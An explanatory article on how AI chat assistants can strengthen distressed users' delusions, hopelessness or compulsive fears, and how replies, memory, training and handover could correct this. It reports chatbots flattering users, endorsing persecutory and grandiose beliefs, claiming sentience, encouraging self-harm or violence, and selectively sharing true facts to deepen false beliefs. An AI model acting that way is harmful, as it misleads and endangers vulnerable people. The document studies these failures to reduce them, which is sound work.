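# Correcting a deployed AI assistant for a distressed user without reinforcing harmful beliefs

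## What it means to correct an assistant for one user

A chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, answers messages in ordinary language. Many people bring these assistants their worries, quarrels and symptoms. The replies adapt to what the user has typed so far, to notes stored from earlier conversations and, much more slowly, to the ratings that users give. When a user is distressed and holds a belief that makes things worse for them, this adaptation can strengthen the belief. Correcting an assistant for one user means using evidence of such harm to change what the assistant does next with that user. Any way of doing this is a correction pathway.

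Suppose a woman writes at two in the morning, "My colleagues are watching me. They go quiet when I walk in, and there's been a car outside since Sunday. I can't sleep." A reply can adapt to her manner by using short sentences, a slower pace and one question at a time. It can adapt to her apparent needs by asking how long she has been awake, who could come over or stay on the phone, and whether she has a doctor she could ring in the morning. Or it can adapt to her belief by saying, "You're right to trust your instincts. The silence and the car fit together. Start writing down number plates."

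Adapting to her manner and her needs can help, but adapting to her belief is dangerous. The danger is easy to miss because one reply can do all three at once. A gentle tone makes the agreement easier to accept, and the advice about number plates looks like practical help, though it addresses a surveillance problem she may not have. The assistant cannot tell from the chat alone whether she is being watched, and some employers do monitor their staff. The reply is wrong to treat her fear as established when it has no evidence beyond the fear itself.

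*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports the case of a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His exchanges with a chatbot appeared to corroborate his delusions and contradict medical advice. By contrast, a sample reply in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) plainly tells a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts that no aircraft can do this. The reply is also gentle, and it offers breathing exercises and suggests people to call.

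### How an assistant produces a reply

Underneath each assistant is a large language model, a neural network that a developer has trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe what happens at each turn. The software gives the model the whole conversation so far, together with instructions that the company has written and the user does not see, any standing instructions from the user and, in some products, notes from a memory store. All of this text is the context. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats until the reply is complete. In symbols, a reply made of tokens y₁ … yₙ has the probability

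P(y₁ … yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

where c is the context.

The context c includes the woman's phrasing, her sleeplessness and her theory about the car, and the formula doesn't separate them. Nobody can simply switch off the adaptation, because the same dependence on c that lets a reply slow down for her also lets it agree with her. A correction only shifts the probabilities of different replies, so the same message can get a careful reply on one occasion and a credulous one on the next. Each reply also becomes part of the context for the next turn, so the user's beliefs and the assistant's replies can reinforce each other, a loop that Dohnány and colleagues call bidirectional belief amplification.

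While she types, the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix those probabilities) do not change. The assistant seems to get to know her mostly because the context grows longer. The parameters change only in training, which has two stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts a vast body of text well, which produces a system that can continue almost any text, including a paranoid one. Post-training then shapes that system into an assistant. In the form that relies on human ratings, people score sample replies, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. The paper adds that developers now also train on synthetic material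 derived from written principles, though human feedback remains central.

Raters tend to enjoy agreement, and training on their scores passes that preference to the model. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance, based on Claude's willingness to push back, hold a position under challenge, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly. In the results that Willison (2026) quotes, 9% of all the conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

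Those two subjects matter more here than their share of traffic suggests. Suspicion of other people and a sense of special mission are common themes in delusions, and Sharma and colleagues found conversations where Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution and grandiose spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". Newer models seem to do better on average. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also reports that the company has since retired GPT-4o, an older model that press reports link to several deaths. The two-thirds figure is OpenAI's own, and an average over all users doesn't show how often the model is sycophantic toward frightened users.

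### Which beliefs count as harmful

For the purpose of correction, a harmful belief is one that worsens the user's state or leads to dangerous acts. It does not have to be provably false, and delusions are only the most obvious kind.

Depressive hopelessness is another example. When a man writes that he is a burden and that nothing will improve, no one can check his prediction, and agreeing with him can pass for sympathy. The reply "I can see why it feels hopeless" adapts to his manner, while "It does sound hopeless" adapts to his belief. The replies differ by only a few words, so a rater in a hurry might well score them alike.

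A reply can also reinforce a compulsive fear without flattering the user. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may dread having done something terrible without knowing it, and may repeatedly check or seek reassurance. Cancan's *ChatGPT oferă sfaturi periculoase persoanelor cu probleme psihice, avertizează psihologii* describes a study in which a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist tested ChatGPT-5 by playing patients. One character was a teacher with the disorder who feared she had hurt a child without realising it. ChatGPT suggested that she contact the school and the emergency services, which the specialists thought would probably only increase her anxiety. This is a single role-played case reported by a Romanian tabloid, so it doesn't show how often such replies occur. The word "sycophancy" obscures this kind of failure because the reply looks cautious and responsible. The reply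 still adapts to the belief, because it proposes steps that would make sense if the fear were true.

### The pathways of correction

How a model produces a reply limits where a correction can act. A person or an automated system can change the text the model reads, intervene on the reply, change the model's parameters, or bring in someone from outside the chat. The table groups the pathways accordingly.

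| Pathway | Signal that goes in | Who or what acts on it | What changes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the reply | The user's own messages | The model, as its training and instructions have shaped it | Tone and content of the answer | Next reply |
| Run-time intervention | Warning signs across the conversation | Monitoring software, sometimes a second model | The reply, or the model that writes it | Next reply |
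| Memory and advance instructions | Stored notes; rules that the user set while well | The user, and the software that stores and retrieves the notes | The context of later conversations | Next conversation |
| Training on feedback | Ratings, continued use, typed corrections, failures found in review | The developer | The parameters, for all users | Next model version |
| Handover to people | Signs of danger, or the user's request | A relative, trusted contact, clinician or helpline | The help around the user | Minutes to days, depending on who answers |

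A helpline number at the foot of every reply may do good, but it would not be a correction in this sense, because it appears whether or not anything has gone wrong with this user.

Faster corrections rest on less evidence. A change to the next reply can reach the distressed user while she is still typing, but it relies on a handful of messages and what the software can infer from them. Training can draw on thousands of conversations and careful review, but its effects arrive months later. Anthropic's staff, for example, identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic about relationships and built synthetic training conversations from them. They then measured a sycophancy rate in Claude Opus 4.7 that was half that of Opus 4.6. This helps future users, but at the time it did nothing for the people whose conversations had exposed the problem. It corrects the assistant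 for one of them only if that person comes back.

Users also have some control over the assistant. Dohnány and colleagues point out that someone who dislikes a chatbot's persona can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. A person who is sure they are being watched may do the same when the chatbot expresses doubt. If they start a new conversation, they lose any correction that exists only in the old one's context. Handover to other people does not depend on the conversation continuing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the adult may need support. Parents using the company's parental controls already received safety notifications about their teenagers.

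### How many users this concerns

The most widely cited figures come from an October 2025 post by OpenAI. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The shares of messages were lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.03% for emotional attachment. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

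The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million. By February 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users, without new rates. At the old rates, the numbers would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million, but those rates may well not hold, since OpenAI has changed its models since then and had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users did. A more recent OpenAI publication describes MentalHealthBench, a test set of 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies. That percentage is not an update to the earlier rates. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the company cautions that the mix of topics does not reflect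 how often they come up in ChatGPT.

Figures for other assistants are harder to compare. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in 1,000, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. They counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counts weekly users, and they rated the potential for harm because they mostly could not observe what happened to the person afterwards. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% consulted generative AI for mental health advice (22.2% among those aged 18 to 21). Most of the young people who seek such advice from a chatbot are presumably far from a crisis.

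In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for terms related to AI, then read the matching notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes documented chatbot use that worsened psychosis. In 18 of them the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The estimate seems less comparable to OpenAI's than Bergson and colleagues suggest when they write that the two converge. OpenAI counted users with possible signs of illness, whether or not the chatbot had contributed, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose clinicians had noticed and recorded harm from chatbot use. Clinicians who never ask about chatbots can miss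 such cases, so 0.013% is probably too low for that hospital, and it is a poor guide to the rate among the general public.

OpenAI's count shows roughly how common these conversations are. They make up a tiny share of traffic but involve a great many people. The count cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people are already unwell when they open a chatbot, and the 0.07% would include them however good the replies were. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reports so far can suggest mechanisms but cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The count also leaves out much of what makes a belief harmful. OpenAI has no category for compulsive fears or for hopelessness that stops short of suicidal thinking, so the number of users in those states is unknown.

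Because signs of psychosis or mania are rare, false positives are also a problem, which OpenAI compares to screening for an uncommon disease. In a hypothetical population of a million users, 700 (0.07%) show such signs. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, giving an estimate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate. An analyst who knows the error rates can adjust a published estimate, but that adjustment doesn't help a correction pathway that acts on the same flags. About three in five of the people flagged would not be in that state, and each would risk overcorrection through caution, refusal or escalation they did not need.

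## How a conversation can strengthen a harmful belief

A woman who writes at two in the morning that her colleagues are watching her may be only half sure of it. The replies she gets and what she types next partly determine whether she ends the night more or less convinced. Her messages and the replies can reinforce each other in a loop that Dohnány and colleagues call bidirectional belief amplification, even though each step looks fairly innocent on its own.

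The user starts by stating her belief and picks details that fit it. Her message mentions the silence when she walks in and the car outside, but not the colleague who saved her a seat on Tuesday. Most people test ideas this way, looking for what would happen if an idea were true and neglecting what would count against it. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews research on it.

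The assistant then bases its reply on her message. A likely continuation of a story about surveillance is more of the same story, and training on ratings makes the reply even more likely to agree with her.

To her, the assistant's fluent, confident reply looks like a second opinion. Dohnány and colleagues point out that chatbots sound confident whether or not they are right, and that users tend to underestimate how much a chatbot is siding with them. A friend who says "I'm certain" usually has some evidence of their own, but the assistant has only her message. If she treats its agreement as new evidence, she counts her own evidence twice.

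Her stronger belief then goes back into the context. She first wondered whether anyone was watching, but now she writes, "They know I've noticed." The context holds the belief in both her words and the assistant's, so a reply expressing doubt would have to depart from both. A new conversation clears that text, but stored memory or the user herself can bring the belief back. In the logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), one user had a chatbot write a passage meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

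Dohnány and colleagues compare the extreme form of this loop to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. People can reinforce milder beliefs in the same way. Teenage friends who keep validating each other's gloomy thoughts can become more anxious and depressed, a pattern psychologists call co-rumination. However, most of the evidence on chatbots concerns delusions, so applying it to hopelessness or compulsive fear is an extrapolation.

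### Why careful reasoning is not enough protection

It is tempting to think that only a careless or very ill person could get caught in such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examine a simulated user who makes no errors of reasoning. She is weighing two possibilities, such as "vaccines are safe" (true in the simulation) and "vaccines are dangerous" (false), and starts out giving each a probability of one half. Every round of conversation has four steps:

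1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing each with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
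4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Under that assumption, each report multiplies the odds of the opinion it supports by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. Each report is weak evidence, but if the bot gives her 12 more reports for the false belief than against it, the odds reach 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, or just over 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when a user reaches 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds.

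Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy (π). Almost no users spiralled with an impartial bot (π = 0). Spirals were already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and half of all users spiralled at π = 1. A fully sycophantic bot passes on no information about the world, so the opinion a user happens to voice first determines what she comes to believe. A bot that made up reports at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer at every level of π above zero. False reports therefore cause some spirals on their own, and fitting them to the user's opinion causes more.

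Restricting the bot to true statements lowers the spiral rate in the model, but the rate still climbs with π because the bot can choose which true reports to share. In the example above, when vaccines are safe, a random true report favours the false belief 40% of the time. If the bot can choose between two true reports, at least one favours that belief 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. A strictly truthful bot can therefore push the user further into a false belief while she keeps voicing it. In the woman's case, the bot could correctly say that some employers monitor their staff and leave out the many ordinary reasons why a room goes quiet.

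Another remedy is to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates π during the conversation. Spirals become much rarer, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they are still more common than with an impartial bot. Above 0.5 the rate falls, because heavy flattery is easier to detect. If the warned user talks to the truthful bot, spirals are still more common than with an impartial bot from π = 0.2 upwards. A warned user is at more risk from a truthful sycophantic bot than from a lying one, presumably because selective truth is harder to detect.

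Chandra and colleagues seem to go too far in treating their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a spiral. The simulated user hears only from the bot, cannot walk away and begins with no view of her own. A real person may reason less well and still do better, because she can, for example, call her sister or draw on years of experience with her colleagues. The paper itself reports that spirals are rarer when the user starts out assigning the truth a higher probability. The model does establish that a spiral can happen without any flaw in the user's reasoning. Its least realistic assumption, that she has no other source of evidence, is most nearly true for someone who is isolated and awake late at night.

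Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion by another route. In their analysis the user names a hypothesis h, and the bot answers with examples drawn as if h were true. Averaged over many users, the exchange teaches nothing. In symbols,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where d₀ is what the user knew beforehand and d₁ is the bot's example. Individual users who keep receiving examples that fit their own hypothesis nevertheless grow surer of it. They gain confidence without getting any closer to the truth.

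Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 people, who had to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. A person who guesses "each number goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 learns nothing, whereas 2-8-14 shows that the guess is too narrow. Among participants who received random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale between the first round and the third. Among those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. That was statistically equivalent to the result for a version instructed to confirm people's guesses.

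The task took about five minutes and no participant's peace of mind depended on it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a frightened user. The large fall in confidence is still encouraging, because these participants revised their guesses when they saw conflicting examples.

### What simulated and real conversations show

Dohnány and colleagues looked for the whole loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a set level of paranoia. Another played the chatbot in one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The user always began by worrying that the team had left them out of lunch on purpose. A third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

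The team then found that each side's score predicted the other side's next score, after allowing for the speaker's own earlier paranoia, the pairing of personas and the stage of the conversation. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. The first is some evidence of how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoid messages, although the persona prompts shaped those responses. The second is much weaker evidence of how people respond to chatbots, since a language model playing a person may take up the tone of the preceding text simply because it is a language model. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation can reveal little about human thinking and offer it as a proof of concept.

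Moore and colleagues instead studied real users, collecting the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the team could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They used Gemini 3 Flash to label each message according to 28 codes, and its labels matched the majority label from human reviewers on 77.9% of a checked sample.

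Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) quotes Moore describing chatbots that present delusional thoughts in a positive light and dismiss the evidence against them. The paper's overall figure for sycophancy is less helpful because it is given as more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. It also includes messages that merely summarise what the user has said, which good listeners do too.

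After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic talk may keep people in the conversation, or people who are already absorbed may both talk this way and stay longer.

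Some replies were dangerous regardless of what came before them in the conversation. The team confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3% or 17% of cases; the paper gives different figures in different places.

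Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, set out to separate the influences in such logs. Their data also come from 19 people and include 390,447 messages, so this is very probably almost the same collection and not an independent confirmation. They labelled 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion, compared with 28.6% of the chatbots'.

In their statistical model, every endorsing message gives later messages a push, and the push fades with time. For a user's message at turn t,

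log-odds of endorsement = α + β₁z₁(t) + β₂z₂(t),

where α is that person's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated push from the chatbot's messages and z₂ the push from the user's own earlier ones. Each push follows the rule z(t) = e^(−λ)[z(t−1) + u(t)], in which u(t) counts the new endorsing messages and λ sets how fast their influence fades. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. This gives four directions of influence:

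| Direction of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns of the influenced speaker | Average influence across the logs, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longer and is the largest on average, at 1.09, which means that its earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds of another one. Its strength and half-life are not much greater than those of the user's influence on themselves. The average is probably so much higher because the chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did, so the effect of one endorsement had not worn off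 before the next. The model by Chandra and colleagues leaves out this influence because its bot responds only to the user's latest opinion.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom). This counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo what users would have written anyway, but does not rule that idea out. Suppose a user and a chatbot spend an evening discussing a theory of faster-than-light travel. Most of their messages will count as delusional, and each will help to predict the next, whether or not any of them changes the user's mind. A lasting topic could inflate the chatbot's apparent influence on itself in the same way. Researchers can test that influence without risk to anyone by editing a chatbot's earlier replies and seeing what it writes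 next.

### How strong the causal case is

The chat logs come from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The logs can therefore show how a spiral unfolds, but not how often similar conversations end well or what would have happened to these 19 people without a chatbot. The labels also record what people typed, which may differ from what they believed.

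Heavy chatbot use can be a result of illness as well as a cause. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who already believed he was receiving coded messages through online media when clinicians diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. He showed limited improvement after six weeks of medication. His parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive, and he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI system. The chatbot cannot have caused his illness, which began before this change. It may have helped to keep the illness going, or he may have turned to it because he was still unwell.

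Loneliness can also be a factor. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* notes that lonely people may approach AI companions as safe, always-available substitutes for human contact. Other causes can be present too, such as the drug use in the case Shah and Morrin report. Chandra and colleagues open with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. But he also increased his ketamine intake on the chatbot's advice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the conversation from that of the drug.

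*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against chatbots generally amplifying people's leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, asked which way each person was leaning, and randomly assigned some to discuss the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet the chats moved people away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between those with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82.3% had predicted the opposite.

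A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this moderating effect, but choices still ended up no further apart than without a chat, because the useful information in the replies outweighed the sycophancy. This may also explain why the number-rule experiment had a different result. In that experiment, examples were the only information users received, and the chatbot tended to choose ones that fitted the user's guess. An agreeable tone seems to do less harm when the reply also contains something the user had not considered.

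The participants were members of the general public who each made a single choice after a short chat. The study did not examine sleepless people who return to the same fear dozens of times, and the moderating effect may well disappear when such a user has supplied nearly everything in the context. Researchers cannot ethically test this by assigning distressed people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions. On present evidence, chatbots probably strengthen harmful beliefs in some people who are already vulnerable or isolated, but nobody knows how many. Correcting the assistant could still help someone whose belief began elsewhere, provided that its replies are now helping to sustain the belief.

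### A toy model of the loop

A small calculation shows where a correction could act. It is only an illustration: the numbers make the arithmetic easy and do not come from data. Let b(t) be the strength of the user's belief at turn t, and a(t) the strength with which the assistant's reply endorses it. Then

b(t+1) = r·b(t) + e·a(t)

a(t) = s·b(t) + k·a(t−1).

The four constants correspond to the four directions of influence that Mehta and colleagues estimate. The constant r is the share of the user's belief that persists by itself from one turn to the next, and e is the weight the user gives to the assistant's endorsement. The constant s is the extent to which the assistant's reply takes up the user's belief, and k is the extent to which it follows the assistant's previous reply.

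Suppose r = 0.9, so that the belief would fade by 10% a turn if left alone, e = 0.25 and, for now, k = 0. Each turn then multiplies the belief by r + e·s. With a sycophantic assistant (s = 0.8), the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the belief grows by 10% a turn. With a more careful one (s = 0.2), it is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the belief shrinks by 5% a turn. After ten turns, the belief is about 2.6 times its original strength with the sycophantic assistant and 0.6 times with the more careful one.

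Now let the careful assistant also follow its own earlier replies, with k = 0.6. Each endorsement echoes through later replies, so the total effect of s becomes s(1 + k + k² + …) = s/(1−k). The belief grows in the long run whenever

r + e·s/(1−k) > 1.

With s = 0.2 and k = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.9 + 0.05/0.4 = 1.025, so the belief grows again, eventually by about 2% a turn. If the conversation starts with no earlier endorsement, the belief first drops to 93% of its original strength over the first few turns and exceeds its original strength only at turn eight, so this assistant would have passed a five-turn safety test.

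The echo also delays a correction made mid-conversation. Suppose the belief is at 1 and the last reply endorsed it with strength 0.8. If someone then cuts s to 0.2 but leaves k at 0.6, the next reply still endorses the belief with strength 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the belief rises to 1.07. With k = 0, the belief would have fallen to 0.95.

The table shows what each kind of correction might change, starting from r = 0.9, e = 0.25, s = 0.2 and k = 0.6. The last column gives the value below which growth stops if the other three constants stay the same.

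| Term | Corrections that could lower it | Growth stops below |
|---|---|---|
| s, the reply takes up the user's belief | Different wording; an advance instruction not to confirm certain fears; training | 0.16 |
| k, the reply follows the assistant's earlier replies | A run-time intervention that removes past endorsements or brings in a model that has not read them; training on how to recover from a bad reply | 0.5 |
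| e, the user gives weight to the endorsement | A warning about sycophancy; a trusted person who offers a different view | 0.2 |
| r, the belief persists by itself | Questions that help the user to test the belief; sleep, treatment and contact with other people | 0.875 |

Memory differs slightly because it also sets the starting values of the next conversation. Deleting a stored endorsement resets a(t−1) to zero, but if the four constants stay the same, the belief begins to strengthen again after a few turns.

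The table also shows why the causal dispute matters. If chatbots merely echo their users, e is close to zero, and lowering s or k will improve the replies but have little effect on the belief. The larger e is for a particular person, the more a corrected reply can affect their belief.

Real beliefs do not grow without limit, and the four constants surely differ between people and from night to night. The model is probably most misleading about disagreement. In the equations, a reply that flatly contradicts the user has a negative a(t) and always weakens the belief, but Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails.

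## What a corrective reply should say

Since neither agreement nor contradiction works well, clinicians try to take a person's distress seriously without endorsing the belief that the person uses to explain it. They also steer the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) uses the clinical term non-collusive empathy for this approach.

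Distressed users usually state a feeling and its explanation in the same sentence. Someone who writes "I'm terrified because they've tapped my phone" knows better than anyone that she is terrified, but she may be wrong about the phone. Her explanation is often based on an experience she probably did have, such as hearing a click on the line. A reply can accept that she is terrified and that she heard a click, while leaving open what caused it.

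Suppose the woman who thinks her colleagues are watching her writes again: "There was a click when I rang my sister. They've got into my phone now. Do you believe me?" The table gives four possible replies.

| Reply | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Yes. A click is a classic sign of a tap, and it fits with the car. Stop using that phone." | She feels believed and grows surer. She also loses her line to her sister. |
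| Flat contradiction | "No. Nobody is listening to your calls. These are paranoid thoughts and you need to see a doctor." | She may feel insulted and defend the belief. The assistant has also claimed to know something it cannot know. |
| Refusal | "I can't help with this topic. If you are in crisis, please contact a helpline." | The belief gets no support, but she is still frightened and alone, and may look for a chatbot that agrees. |
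| Acknowledgement with a reality check | "That must have been frightening, and I believe you heard a click. I don't know what caused it. Lines click for plenty of dull reasons, so I wouldn't take it as proof. What else could it have been? And could your sister stay on the phone with you, or come over?" | She gets sympathy, an honest answer and a reason to contact her sister. She may still hear only the sympathy, or only the doubt. |

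In the last reply, the assistant tells her which part of her account it accepts. A vague "I hear you" would leave her question unanswered, and she could easily take it for a yes. The suggestion about her sister is also safer than the question about other causes, because company helps regardless of what caused the click. Nobody has compared these four replies in people with her symptoms, so the effects in the table are inferences from clinical research and tests on models.

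### What clinicians do with a delusion

*Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect on delusions?* reports much concern before the 1990s that working directly on a delusion would make it worse. Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis departed from that view by having therapist and patient examine the evidence for the belief together, think of other explanations, notice what doesn't fit and set up small experiments to test the belief. The benefits are modest and vary between trials, and *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta‐Synthesis of Service User's Experiences* notes that challenging a patient's interpretations does not consistently predict improvement. Borrowing a therapist's questions may therefore not help much on its own, and an assistant also lacks the working relationship in which a therapist asks them.

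A psychiatrist meeting a patient for the first time is in a position closer to the assistant's. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues, 2014) identifies 296 exchanges about delusions in recordings of 14 such meetings at a hospital in Rome. In 127 of them, the psychiatrist asked about the belief. In 117, the psychiatrist questioned it, by challenging it (76) or raising other explanations (41). The other 52 dealt with the patient's emotions, behaviour or reasons for being in hospital. The abstract calls questioning the less common approach, which doesn't match these counts.

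Questioning sometimes put patients on the defensive. When a psychiatrist asked one patient whether there was any chance of a mistake, the patient answered, "I am not wrong at all." Asking when a belief was weaker went better. Another patient agreed that the thoughts went away when he or she felt stronger and less exhausted. An assistant could ask the woman whether her colleagues seem as sinister after a good night's sleep, so she could doubt the belief without losing an argument. Zangrilli and colleagues did not measure how the patients fared afterwards, so the recordings show only their immediate reactions.

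Lüllmann and Lincoln (2013), in *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, asked 82 healthy students to imagine being convinced that someone was persecuting them and monitoring their phone and internet, and then to role-play a consultation with a clinician. The clinician told some students, chosen at random, that the belief was not real and was a symptom of mental illness. With the rest, she expressed understanding for their feelings, said that she sometimes felt observed too, and mentioned research on similar thoughts in the general population. These students were more willing to accept treatment from her and to accept psychological treatment, with medium-sized effects. The two groups did not differ in their willingness to take medication.

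However, comments from seven participants indicated that the understanding clinician had confirmed their paranoid thoughts. Lüllmann and Lincoln consider this less harmful than offending a patient, but that judgement may not hold for a chatbot. A clinician can correct the misunderstanding at the next appointment, whereas a chatbot user can return to the same belief within minutes and build on the last answer. The experiment can't show that contradiction itself put people off, because the clinician who contradicted them also offered less empathy. An assistant cannot honestly claim to have felt observed, though it can say that such thoughts are common.

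### Why one wording does not suit every condition

A reality check may help someone who has mistaken a click for a sign of surveillance, but for a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder it can become part of the illness. Suppose an assistant tells the teacher who fears she has hurt a child, "There's no sign that you hurt anyone." This is kind and, as far as anyone knows, true, but it calms her only for a while, and then she needs to hear it again. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains that reassurance keeps the disorder going because it passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it and prevents the sufferer from finding out that the feared consequences do not follow.

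When other people help with a compulsion in this way, clinicians call it accommodation. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), which discusses the disorder and generative AI, notes that accommodation tends to make symptoms worse. Relatives get tired of answering, which at least limits the accommodation, but an assistant will keep answering however many times the user asks.

The first time a user asks a worried question, the assistant should answer it honestly. By the fifth time, it might say: "You've asked this several times tonight, and I think another answer would calm you for only a few minutes. It's horrible to leave the question open. What would you be doing now if you did?" It isn't clear where support ends and harmful reassurance begins, and *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* points out that researchers lack adequate definitions of either. An assistant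 that withheld reassurance from everyone who asked twice would fail people with ordinary worries.

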